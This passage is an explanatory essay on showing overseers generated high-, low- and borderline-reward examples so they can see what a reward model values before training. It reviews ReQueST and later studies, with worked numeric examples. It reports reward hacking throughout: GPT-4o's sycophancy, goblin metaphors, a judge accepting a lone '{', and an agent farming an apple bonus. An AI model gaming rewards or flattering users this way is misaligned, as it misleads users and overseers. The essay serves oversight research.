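# Generated examples as a way to understand what a reward model values

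## Reward models and the proposal to show people examples

A reward model is a learned function that scores a piece of behaviour. Its developers intend the score to predict how much people would approve of that behaviour. The behaviour can be a chatbot's reply to a prompt or a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, such as a few seconds of a car driving. Training an AI system takes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores in place of further human judgments.

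In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) call reward models "the most direct and explicit encoding of human values in AI systems" and say that the field mostly treats them as disposable. But a mistake in a reward model can pass into any system trained with it. One suggestion for finding such mistakes early is to generate examples that the reward model scores very high or very low, or that lie near one of its decision boundaries, and show them to the people overseeing the training.

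### A score without reasons

For language, the usual recipe starts from comparisons, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. An annotator sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers take a language model, add a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number, and adjust the whole until chosen replies tend to outscore rejected ones. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

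P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 implies about a 73% chance that a person prefers the first reply, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training then minimizes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons. When the chosen reply is ahead by 1, the loss is about 0.31. When it is behind by 1, the loss is about 1.31, so pairs in the wrong order pull hardest on the model.

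The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves each predicted preference unchanged. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and an overseer (the person responsible for judging whether a reward model or AI system has learned the intended objective) cannot read it as a mark out of ten.

Comparing two scores shows which reply a reward model prefers, but not which features led to the preference. If reply A scores 1 point higher than reply B, it might be because A was correct, because it was longer, or because it opened with a compliment. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point about reward models in general in *RewardExplainer*. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists the "single opaque scalar output" among the design's weaknesses. The training data usually lack the reasons too, because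 annotators record which reply they chose but not why. The model can therefore lower its loss by rewarding any feature that happens to correlate with their choices.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative ones, which add a written critique. The overseer can read the critique, but it is another output of the same model, and someone still has to check that the faults it lists are the ones that affect the score.

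### From scores to behaviour

Reinforcement learning uses the reward model's scores to shape behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. OpenAI gives the language model a prompt, has it write several replies, rates them with the reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated replies more likely. An agent that plans ahead can use the scores more directly, by searching for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total and carrying out the first action. Both methods favour high-scoring behaviour, whatever that behaviour is.

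Reward hacking is getting a high score from a reward model without doing what people wanted. The term is now also used for related problems, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) separates exploiting a learned reward, which is the concern here, from gaming visible test cases or tampering with the environment in which tests run. The most common form is the one described in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), in which the system being trained amplifies surface traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists length bias and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) as examples of reward hacking.

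Two episodes at OpenAI show how this looks in a product, though both involve a mixture of reward signals rather than a single reward model. In April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes its combined changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In the later case, a reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. The goblin mentions also spread to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, training of GPT-5.5 had begun before the company found the cause.

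*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is a sign of progress, but the result is about finished models and doesn't show what errors are in the reward models used to train them.

### The proposal

People discovered the goblins by reading the output of a trained system. The proposal is to have an overseer read examples earlier, before anyone trains against the reward model. A search procedure generates inputs that the model scores as high as possible, inputs that it scores as low as possible, and inputs near a boundary in its judgment. The overseer then decides whether the model scores good and bad behaviour correctly.

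*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of this proposal for agents, called ReQueST. One of its test domains is a car-racing video game. The correct label for a moment of play is "good" if the car drives onto a new patch of road, "unsafe" if it leaves the road, and "neutral" if it is on road it has already covered. Suppose a developer has trained a reward model on such labels, and an overseer asks to see some clips.

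The high-reward clip shows the car cutting a corner across the grass to reach new road sooner. The overseer can see that the bonus for new road outweighs the penalty for leaving the road, so an agent trained on these scores would learn to drive over grass. The low-reward clip shows the car spinning in a field, which deserves a low reward. To find the borderline clip, the developer trained several copies of the reward model from different random starting points and searched for a scene on which they disagree. If the clip shows two wheels over the edge of the tarmac, people would disagree about it too, and there is little to fix. If it shows a car in the middle of an ordinary road, there is a gap in the training data.

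The example of the car cutting across the grass is invented, but the reasoning about it closely follows Reddy and colleagues. They expected users to stop giving feedback once the highest- and lowest-scoring behaviours looked right and those with uncertain scores also looked ambiguous to the users. They called this a safer way to debug a reward model than releasing the agent and watching what it does. However, this was a side benefit of a method for collecting labels, and their experiments used simulated users, programs that supply the correct labels in place of a person. The experiments therefore did not test whether a person would notice a flaw like the car crossing the grass.

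### Three links in the claim

The proposal works only if the examples reflect the reward model faithfully, people who see them correctly infer what the model rewards, whether or not its developers intended it, and that inference helps them catch a flaw. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe the first two conditions for explanations of AI systems in general, and observe that researchers have studied faithfulness at length but have hardly studied human understanding. The third condition is needed because understanding a reward model doesn't improve safety unless the overseer acts on it.

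Generated examples start with an advantage in faithfulness because the score attached to a clip is the reward model's own output, whereas many explanation methods approximate a complicated model with a simpler one. The selection of clips can still mislead an overseer, who sees only a handful from an enormous space. The search that found them may have favoured realistic scenes or covered only a small part of that space. How much a set of examples can reveal about a reward model, even in principle, is a separate question.

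People can draw the wrong inference even from faithful evidence, as Baer and colleagues found in an experiment. They showed 200 people wavy curves with a highlighted region and asked them to predict which of two classes an AI would assign. The experimenters simulated the AI, so they knew its rule exactly. A peak in the decisive region meant one class and a valley meant the other. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then faced 20 without. Average accuracy was 69% when the highlighting fully covered the decisive region, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 62.5% at 85% overlap, and fell to about 54% at 70% overlap and 53% at 55% overlap.

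The averages hide a split among the 51 people who saw correct highlighting on every trial. Some did very well, others stayed near chance, and only 14 could name the pattern that decided the class. The experimenters chose curves because nobody has intuitions about them, so it isn't safe to apply these numbers to reward models. Driving clips and chatbot replies are full of meaning, which could make the objective easier to spot or could tempt viewers to read their own values into what they see.

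Finding a flaw in a reward model is easier than finding one that training will exploit. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied language models that judge whether mathematics answers are right or wrong during training. One judge accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer on 63% of problems, although on real answers it was more accurate than the model it derived from. To identify which weaknesses training would exploit, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the judge accepts a bad pattern by how often the model in training produces it, and called the product "exposure". Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main training runs. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

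The researchers had to plant the patterns in the model beforehand to get any exploitation. Of 174,760 replies from the unmodified model, only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns under study. The models were small and the judges gave verdicts instead of graded scores, but the result has a clear implication for high-reward examples. A bizarre input with a top score proves that the reward model has a flaw, but whether training would ever reach that flaw also depends on the model being trained.

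People also have to act on what they notice. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the automated evaluations looked good and trial users liked the model. The testers were talking to a trained chatbot rather than inspecting examples from a reward model, but an overseer who reports a worrying clip could easily be overruled in the same way.

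### Testing understanding by prediction

The easy way to check whether an overseer has inferred the right objective is to ask whether they feel they understand it. The alternative is a prediction test, in which a person who has seen examples or explanations predicts what the model will do or prefer in new cases, and the experimenters count the correct predictions.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early and careful test of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. In one form, forward simulation, the person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In the other, counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with the model's output and predicts what happens when the input changes. The 32 participants, all undergraduates with some computer science or statistics, made predictions about two classifiers, one for the sentiment of film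 reviews and one for people's income. They predicted the same cases first without explanations and then with them, so that any gain came from the explanations.

Of five explanation methods, one that assigns weights to input features raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income data. Another, which shows a similar known case and is the closest of the five to teaching by example, raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 9.5 points. There were no other clear improvements, though the samples were small and the margins of error wide.

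Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed why the system "thought what it did". Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. For the film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A combination of several methods received some of the highest ratings but had no clear benefit. Baer and colleagues later found that self-ratings did track accuracy, but only when the explanations were fully correct. This is a problem because readers in practice cannot tell whether an explanation is correct, and their feeling of understanding is uninformative when the explanation is flawed, which is when a warning would be useful.

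A prediction test for a reward model would show people some scored clips and then ask which of two new clips scores higher. Reward models mostly agree with human taste, since developers train them to, so a participant could do well by picking the clip with the better driving and ignoring the examples. Hase and Bansal guarded against the equivalent problem by balancing cases in which the classifier was right with cases in which it was wrong. A reward model test would need plenty of pairs in which the higher-scoring clip is not the one people would ordinarily prefer. A language model could replace the participants cheaply, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulators can bypass the explanations.

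### Other ways to show what a model has learned

Feature visualization generates an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a neural network. This input shows what that part responds to, whereas a high-reward example shows what raises the whole model's score.

A counterfactual explanation shows an input beside a changed version of it, so the reader can see which change alters the output. To apply this to reward models, He and colleagues take two replies, strengthen a behaviour in the lower-scoring one, weaken it in the higher-scoring one, and check whether each score moves as expected.

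A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Like the system cards that OpenAI publishes for big launches, it is the developer's own account, so readers will find a flaw there only if the developer knew about it and wrote it down.

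## How the examples are generated

The behaviour that would expose a flaw in a reward model has often never happened, so recordings are a poor source of clips for an overseer to watch. Reddy and colleagues therefore generate the clips with a program. Their method, ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), trains a simulator, searches inside it for clips with chosen properties, has a user label them, and retrains the reward model on the labels. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

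### A simulator and four classifiers

For the car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues recorded an agent acting at random and trained a neural network on the recordings. No person had to watch or label anything at this stage. The network learned which opening scenes are common and what tends to follow when the car does a given thing in a given place. Write s₀ for the opening state, a₀ for the first action, s₁ for the state that follows, and τ for the whole trajectory. The simulator then assigns the trajectory a probability proportional to

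p(τ) = p(s₀) × p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The formula has no term for how likely the actions are, so strange driving, such as spinning in a field, doesn't lower a clip's probability as long as the car moves the way cars in the game do. The probability does fall if the clip opens on an odd scene or if the car jumps half the length of the track between two frames.

Each frame of the game consists of 12,288 numbers (64 by 64 pixels in three colours). An encoder network compresses a frame to 32 numbers, and a decoder turns them back into a picture. Searching over the compressed version saves computation and keeps the pictures looking roughly like the game.

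The reward model is a classifier that sorts each step of a trajectory into "good", "unsafe" or "neutral". The developer fixes a reward for each category in advance, and a step's score is the average of those rewards, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. In the racing game, a good step is worth 10, an unsafe one −1 and a neutral one 0. If the classifier puts 30% on good, 50% on unsafe and 20% on neutral, the step scores 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. A second test domain, a navigation task, uses 1, −10 and 0, so the same probabilities give −4.7.

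A high-reward clip reflects the developer's constants as well as what the classifier has learned. In the invented clip where the car cuts across the grass, the classifier may have labelled every frame correctly. The clip can still score highly because one new patch of road earns one point more than nine steps on grass lose. More labels would not fix this, because the user only chooses categories, so the developer would have to change the constants.

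Reddy and colleagues train four copies of the classifier on the same labels, each from a different random starting point. They average the four outputs to get the prediction and use the spread among them as a rough measure of how well the labels determine that prediction.

### Four searches

Each search looks for a trajectory that maximizes some objective J(τ), and ReQueST uses four of them:

- The predicted reward, added up over the clip. The user should catch cases of reward hacking here.
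- The same sum with its sign reversed, which produces low-reward examples. Unsafe behaviour is rare in ordinary recordings, and these clips let the user confirm that the model has the right notion of it.
- Disagreement among the four classifiers.
- Novelty, measured as distance from the clips that the user has already labelled. Reddy and colleagues added this because disagreement between neural networks is an unreliable guide, especially early in training.

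The search is gradient-based. It starts with a trajectory, calculates how J would change if each action and each compressed frame changed slightly, moves all of them a little in the direction that raises J, and repeats. Reddy and colleagues cite feature visualization, a similar method, as one of their inspirations. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so researchers studying language reward models search over tokens instead. Once the search has produced one clip per objective, the user labels every step, the developer retrains the four classifiers, and the next round begins.

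In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a small round goal and avoid a small round trap. Reddy and colleagues first trained the reward model on a few demonstrations, which contained many neutral positions on the way to the goal, a few good ones inside it, and nothing about the trap. The first high-reward examples put the agent in the far upper right corner, well beyond the goal, because positions further up and to the right had been better in the demonstrations and the model had extrapolated that pattern too far. After the user labelled the corner neutral, the high-reward examples moved into the goal and the low-reward examples gathered in the trap. The disagreement search produced examples at the edges of both regions, and the novelty search produced examples in the corners of the map.

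A person might well have seen the mistake in that first batch at once, but here a program supplied the labels.

Reddy and colleagues claim that the clips "reveal what the reward model has learned", but none of their experiments used the three signs that the user can stop labelling: high-reward clips that look good, low-reward clips that look bad, and disputed clips that the user also finds hard to judge. The researchers plotted performance against the number of labels, which came from a program that looks up correct answers and can't judge when to stop.

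### The realism penalty

A reward model gives a score to any input, including scenes that could never occur, and a search on J alone is likely to end up among them. ReQueST therefore looks for the trajectory that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where λ is a number, zero or larger, that the developer chooses. The second term is the realism penalty. The less probable the simulator finds a trajectory, the further log p(τ) falls and the more the trajectory loses.

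Suppose the search for a high-reward example has three candidate clips. In clip A, the car teleports down the track, landing on one new patch of road after another. In clip B, it cuts a corner across the grass, which makes the clip somewhat less probable because the simulator has little data on how cars slide on grass. In clip C, it drives round the bend normally.

| Clip | Reward J | log p | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 1 |
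|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, teleports | 10 | −40 | 10 | 6 | −30 |
| B, cuts the corner | 7 | −8 | 7 | 6.2 | −1 |
| C, drives normally | 4 | −2 | 4 | 3.8 | 2 |
| Selected | | | A | B | C |

λ sets how much reward to trade for a given gain in log-probability. At λ = 0.1, a gain of ten units of log-probability offsets a loss of one point of reward. These units are large. With natural logarithms, the gap of 32 between A and B makes A about 80 trillion times less probable than B, and the gap of 6 between B and C makes B about 400 times less probable than C. Clip A has the highest combined score for any λ below about 0.094, clip B from there up to 0.5, and clip C above 0.5.

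An overseer who is shown clip A learns that the reward model scores impossible motion highly, which is of little use because no car will ever teleport. An overseer who is shown clip C sees sensible driving and may conclude that the model is fine, although a trained agent could find the shortcut in clip B and score higher by using it. The search produces an example of this more important flaw only at intermediate values of λ. Since an overseer can't tell from clip C alone that the penalty removed two higher-scoring candidates, it would make sense to run the same search at several values of λ and show the results together.

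Unrealistic clips can also lead to misleading labels. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on training simulators from human judgments, gives the example of a maze in which the simulated agent can pass through walls. Someone judging progress towards the exit may well prefer a clip in which the agent goes through a wall, because the agent gets there faster. A reward model trained on that preference gives higher reward to behaviour that is possible only because of a simulator error.

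In the racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that the search produced incomprehensible clips even at high values of the penalty weight λ. They therefore started every clip from a real frame and restricted the search to outcomes that the simulator predicted. They write λ = ∞ for the strictest setting, in which the search chooses the actions and the simulator generates everything that follows.

At that setting, the car in the high-reward example drives down the road and takes a turn, and in the low-reward example it leaves the road as fast as it can. In the disagreement search's example, the car drives to the edge of the road and slows down. In the novelty search's example, it stands still, since nearly all the training clips showed a moving car. With λ = 0, the behaviours were mostly similar but looked less real, and the novelty search sent the car towards the white void beyond the edge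 of the map.

### Three meanings of "borderline"

High and low reward are easy to define, but "borderline" can mean several things, and they call for different responses from an overseer.

Uncertainty can mean that two clips score almost the same, or that the classifier gives "good" and "unsafe" about the same probability for a single clip. Choosing the cases a model is least certain how to label is an old technique, which Settles (2009) calls uncertainty sampling in *Active Learning Literature Survey*.

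Uncertainty can also mean that several trained copies of a model disagree, which is what ReQueST measures. Suppose all four classifiers give a scene a 50% chance of being good and a 50% chance of being unsafe. Their disagreement is zero. For another scene, two classifiers give 90% good and two give 10%. The average is 50% for both scenes, but the disagreement for the second is about 0.37. Reddy and colleagues calculate this as the mean Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, between each classifier's prediction and the average of the four. Their search would pass over the first scene and pick the second. Settles explains that such cases are worth labelling because, if two models agree on all the labelled data but disagree on a new case, the existing labels don't determine the answer for that case.

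Finally, people may find the case ambiguous, which no calculation on the reward model can establish. In *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997) cite psychological studies in which people are inconsistent about exactly where a concept ends. They propose letting the person answer "I don't know", and in one version of their theory any final classification of such cases counts as correct. That seems right for reward models too, since the developer can defend either score for a clip that viewers disagree about.

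An overseer who is told only that a clip is "borderline" cannot apply ReQueST's third stopping sign, which requires comparing the last two meanings.

### Blends of a 5 and a 7

An older problem with borderline examples is that people may not recognise what they show. In 1992 Baum and Lang tried to train a classifier to tell two handwritten digits apart, starting from one image of each, say a 5 and a 7. Blending the two in different proportions gives a series of images that runs from one to the other. If people can say where the 5 turns into a 7, the algorithm can use their answer to place its boundary.

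According to Settles, many of the images contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrids with no natural meaning. Angluin and colleagues describe a typical image as a random-looking blur midway between the digits and report that people's answers were very inconsistent. The episode has become a standard argument against having people label generated examples.

*Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) quotes Baum and Lang's original report. Baum and Lang expected people to make errors if they had to type a label for each image that flashed up, so they let people scan through blends of two starting images with a mouse and click on the one "right at the edge of recognizability". The resulting classifier did worse than three standard algorithms that received additional real examples. It also did worse than a baseline that put the boundary halfway between the two starting images without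 using the clicks. It beat only a method that put the boundary through the midpoint at a random angle. Baum and Lang suggested that this task was outside human competence.

Bary objects that finding the edge of recognisability is unintuitive, that other questions would suit people better, and that the algorithm didn't use extra real examples. These are fair points. Judging whether a clip shows good or bad driving is easier than finding the exact blend at which a 5 becomes a 7. The experiment is still a reason to be more careful with borderline examples than with high- or low-reward ones, because the search for borderline examples targets the cases that people judge least consistently.

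Later researchers kept generated examples closer to real ones. Bary studied a rule that lets the algorithm make only a small change to an example it already has, such as swapping one word in a real sentence. This rule sets a hard limit on distance from a real example, whereas ReQueST penalizes improbable examples. Schumann and Rehbein (2019), in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis for Semi-Supervised Sentence Classification*, generated whole sentences with a variational autoencoder, the same kind of model that ReQueST uses for images. Their classifier did about as well as ones trained on sentences picked from a pool of real text, and annotation took substantially less time. So people can label generated examples if the generator is good enough, at least when the task is as familiar as classifying sentences.

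### Results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in three domains (handwritten digits, the navigation task and the racing game), with three random seeds in each. In navigation and racing, the simulated user assigned the labels good, unsafe and neutral using the true rule. For the digits, the simulated user was a separate classifier with access to all the labelled data. Only the disagreement and novelty searches applied to the digits, because naming a digit involves no sequence of behaviour to score.

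In the navigation task, the final reward model classified every unsafe state as unsafe, and the agent that used it never entered the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared this with two methods that collect clips by running an agent in the training environment. The agent follows the current reward model in one method and acts at random in the other. The reward models trained with these methods recognised none of the unsafe states, and the agents that used them failed 75% of the time.

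Much of this gap comes from the set-up. Training began in the lower left corner, from which the two comparison methods rarely reached the trap, while the test began in the upper right, close to it. Each of ReQueST's navigation clips was a single step from the start to any position on the map, with λ = 0, so the search could place the agent directly in the trap to get a label for it. Reddy and colleagues describe the task as a sanity check in which λ = 0 should do best and λ = ∞ should fail. When they tested the digit and navigation models under the same conditions as in training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods, and in some cases worse.

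Comparing the searches with random samples from the same simulator separates the benefit of searching from the benefit of having a simulator. In the racing game, searching produced a clearly better agent. With digits and navigation, it mainly reduced the number of labels needed.

The best λ was an intermediate value for digits, 0 for navigation (where Reddy and colleagues tried only 0 and ∞), and ∞ for racing. They attribute the racing result partly to similar training and testing conditions and partly to the difficulty users would have in interpreting unrealistic clips. The second reason is plausible, but the experiment used a simulated user, so it doesn't show how much realism a person needs.

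Reddy and colleagues also removed the four searches one at a time. In the racing game, removing the search for low-reward examples hurt most. In navigation, only removing the disagreement search made the reward model less accurate. Removing the search for high-reward examples did no harm, even though those clips had exposed the model's mistaken extrapolation past the goal. A search can therefore be unnecessary for training and still produce the most informative examples for a person. The experiments could not detect this benefit because they measured only the reward model's accuracy and the agent's success.

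### Human contractors in a 3D world

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated user with paid contractors. The agent sees a 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version it can fall off the edge, and in the other it must not touch two red blocks, because the distance between them determines a conventionally trained agent's reward.

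Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total recording safe exploration for the simulator. For the reward model, a contractor spent 8 hours watching 500 clips of random movement and drawing a curve under each to show how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. Rahtz and colleagues then searched for 100 clips with the highest predicted reward and 100 with the lowest, but did not use the disagreement or novelty searches. The search adjusted only the actions, as in the strictest setting for the racing game. A contractor spent 2 more hours drawing curves for these 200 clips.

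At the cliff edge, the approach led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than standard reinforcement learning, and all of its falls were contractors' mistakes while recording. The finished agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for random movement. The standard agent ate all three, but only after more than 900 falls. Rahtz and colleagues also varied the total number of curves and found that performance levelled off at about 250. They varied random and optimized clips together, so this result does not show how much the 200 optimized clips contributed.

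Human contractors looked at high- and low-reward examples, which makes this study the closest test so far of the situation in the proposal. But their instructions specified what reward to draw, so they were not working out what the model valued. They had to draw 0 if no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, and up to 10 for one right in front of the agent, and to drop to −10 near the edge or a block. They also had to draw 0 if the picture became too blurry to make out. This rule is sensible for collecting data, but it meant that clips nobody could interpret went into the training set as neutral.

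The generated clips were often blurry. Apples flickered in and out of existence as the agent moved, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours. The predicted reward fluctuated with the picture, so a viewer would have had trouble telling an error in the reward model from an error in the simulator.

In principle, a person decides when the reward model is good enough. Rahtz and colleagues tried several ways of deciding this and "ultimately didn't feel very satisfied" with them. Error on held-out data poorly predicted how well the agent did. The strongest signal came from steering through the simulator by hand while watching a live graph of the predicted reward. This quickly showed whether the model responded to an apple, but it was too slow for comparing many models. In the end they chose the reward model's settings by running agents in the actual environment and seeing which did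 best. They point out that this would not be possible in a real application, and inspecting clips beforehand is meant to replace it.

The clips would not have revealed a flaw in a hand-written bonus. Rahtz and colleagues added this bonus of 100 points because an agent rewarded for being near an apple gains nothing by eating it. The agent received the bonus when the predicted reward rose to 0.7 or more and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as happens when a nearby apple vanishes. The agent found that it could walk up to an apple, turn sharply away, look back and collect the bonus again. The search for high-reward examples maximized only the learned score, so nothing in it favored this behavior. An overseer can catch such a flaw only if the search maximizes the same total reward as the agent, including any bonus.

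Rahtz and colleagues also tried the original three labels in place of curves, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had almost nothing to learn from. They suspect that the search also worked less well. If the score changes only at the instant an apple disappears, small changes to the actions don't affect it, so the search has no slope to follow. They could not check this because the reward models were too poor.

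### Newer methods

The repeated cycle of search, labels and retraining is resource-intensive, and the user has to stay available throughout. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) presents DROPJ, a method that removes this cycle. The paper names ReQueST as the closest method to DROPJ. A person plays the racing game inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, driving badly on purpose some of the time. The program cuts the recording into short segments and shows random pairs. A person then picks the better segment in each pair and gives a reason. Rejecting a segment for safety reasons counts for more in training than an ordinary preference.

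Kazantzidis and colleagues had real users supply the labels. They argue that a program cannot do this because the game's built-in reward does not apply to frames generated by a simulator instead of the game. They measured the agent's score, its crash rates, the number of questions and the computing time. Having a person generate the clips cut computing time significantly compared with other strategies and sometimes improved driving.

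DROPJ's clips are made before the reward model exists, so they cannot show an overseer what the model has learned. To inspect the finished model, the overseer would have to run a search like the ones in ReQueST.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead ties the clips more closely to what is still uncertain about the reward. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a route and how much of it crosses asphalt. The program tracks which weightings fit the user's answers so far. It picks several that differ widely, works out the best trajectory under each, and shows the user the pair whose comparison should narrow down the weights most. It also changes the surroundings, for instance by turning a stretch of road from grass to gravel, until rival weightings lead to different routes.

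Each trajectory in such a pair is a high-reward example under one hypothesis about what the user wants. The pair is borderline in the sense that these hypotheses predict different choices. The user's answer rules out about half of the plausible weightings when half of them firmly predict the first trajectory and half the second. It rules out none when every weighting scores the two trajectories equally, because the user is then equally likely to choose either.

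Twenty-five people compared CRED with two other ways of choosing pairs. In one task, a robot arm was supposed to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics, and in the other, a delivery robot was supposed to avoid asphalt. After six comparisons per task, the median correlation between the learned reward and the intended one was 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for the delivery task. With random movements in randomly altered surroundings, it was 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference for the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also found CRED's pairs easier to choose between, with a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5.

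The random movements had been competitive in the delivery task when simulated users did the choosing. They were more varied because they did not have to reach the destination, but Tung and colleagues found that this made them harder for people to interpret, a problem that had not shown up in the simulations. The researchers tested only whether the robot could infer a preference they had given the participants. They did not ask the participants to predict which route the robot would now favour.

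## What examples can reveal in principle

Even an overseer who reasoned perfectly could learn only a limited amount from a set of examples. This overseer would start with every reward function that could be the right one and eliminate those that an example contradicts. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes an observer who does this while watching a robot. The observer eliminates a candidate objective if a different trajectory would have scored higher under it, and considers the remaining candidates equally likely. Real observers are less exact, because they can't always tell the best trajectory from one that is nearly as good.

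### Two features, two unknown weights

Suppose a reward model scores chatbot replies by the formula

score = w1 × helpfulness + w2 × length,

where both features range from 0 to 5. The overseer knows the formula but not the weights, which are in fact 2 and 1. Write each reply as (helpfulness, length). The search for a high-reward example returns (5, 5), and the search for a low-reward example returns (0, 0).

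The high-reward example rules out negative weights. If the model penalized length, the best reply would be (5, 0). But every pair of positive weights puts (5, 5) at the top, so the example shows the signs of the weights but not their relative size. The low-reward example adds nothing, because every pair of positive weights also puts (0, 0) at the bottom. Seeing the scores helps a little. A gap of 15 between the two scores means the weights add up to 3, but they could still be 2.9 and 0.1 or the reverse.

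| Weights (w1, w2) | Score of (5, 5) | Score of (0, 0) | Score of (3, 1) | Score of (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 4, 2 | 30 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 10, 1 | 55 | 0 | 31 | 23 |
| 1, 3 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 11 |

A borderline pair, here two replies with equal scores, is much more informative. If (3, 1) and (2, 3) tie, then 3w1 + w2 = 2w1 + 3w2, so w1 = 2w2, and one point of helpfulness is worth two points of length. The extreme examples still add information, because weights of −2 and −1 would produce the same tie. A model with those weights would reward short, useless replies, and (5, 5) rules it out.

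Close comparisons can bound the ratio of the weights even if the search finds no exact tie. If (3, 1) beats (2, 2.9) but loses to (2, 3.1), the ratio of the first weight to the second lies between 1.9 and 2.1. (4, 4) beats (1, 1) under any positive weights, so that comparison doesn't narrow the range.

An example is informative only if the reward functions still under consideration disagree about it, and in everyday cases they often agree. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train from a track with people on it to another track. One candidate reward function counts casualties and the other forbids actively harming anyone. They agree whenever one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it, and disagree only in the unusual case where the current track has more people but the other track isn't empty.

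### A feature the overseer never considered

The perfect reasoner can only eliminate candidates on the list. Huang and colleagues assume that the observer already knows which features matter, and they leave how to establish that shared knowledge to future work. This is a large assumption for an overseer looking for flaws, since the flaw may well be a feature nobody thought of.

Suppose the reward model also gives a point for each unit of flattery, again from 0 to 5, so the score is 2 × helpfulness + length + flattery. The borderline pair from before might now be (3, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 0). Neither reply contains flattery, so the overseer correctly works out the ratio of the helpfulness and length weights but learns nothing about the flattery weight.

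A different tie would be misleading. The replies (3, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) both score 7. An overseer who overlooks the one compliment in the second reply sees a tie between (3, 1) and (2, 2) and concludes that helpfulness and length count equally.

The high-reward example is (5, 5, 5), a long and helpful reply full of compliments. The search pushes every rewarded feature to its limit, including those missing from the overseer's list, which makes them hard to overlook. This one example is consistent with the two-feature formula, under which flattery makes no difference and the top reply could contain any amount of it. But if ten searches from different starting points all end in maximum flattery, that is unlikely to be a coincidence.

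The example shows that flattery raises the reward, but not by how much. If its weight were 0.01 instead of 1, the top reply would still be (5, 5, 5). A sensible overseer would therefore use extreme examples to discover features and borderline pairs to measure their weights. Discovery can still fail if the realism penalty removes the flattering replies or if a reader can't see the feature.

Extreme examples can also show an overseer where a real reward model's preference reverses, because such models are not weighted sums of a few features. If the score rose with length up to 3 and then fell, the top reply would have a length of 3.

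### What stays open however many examples there are

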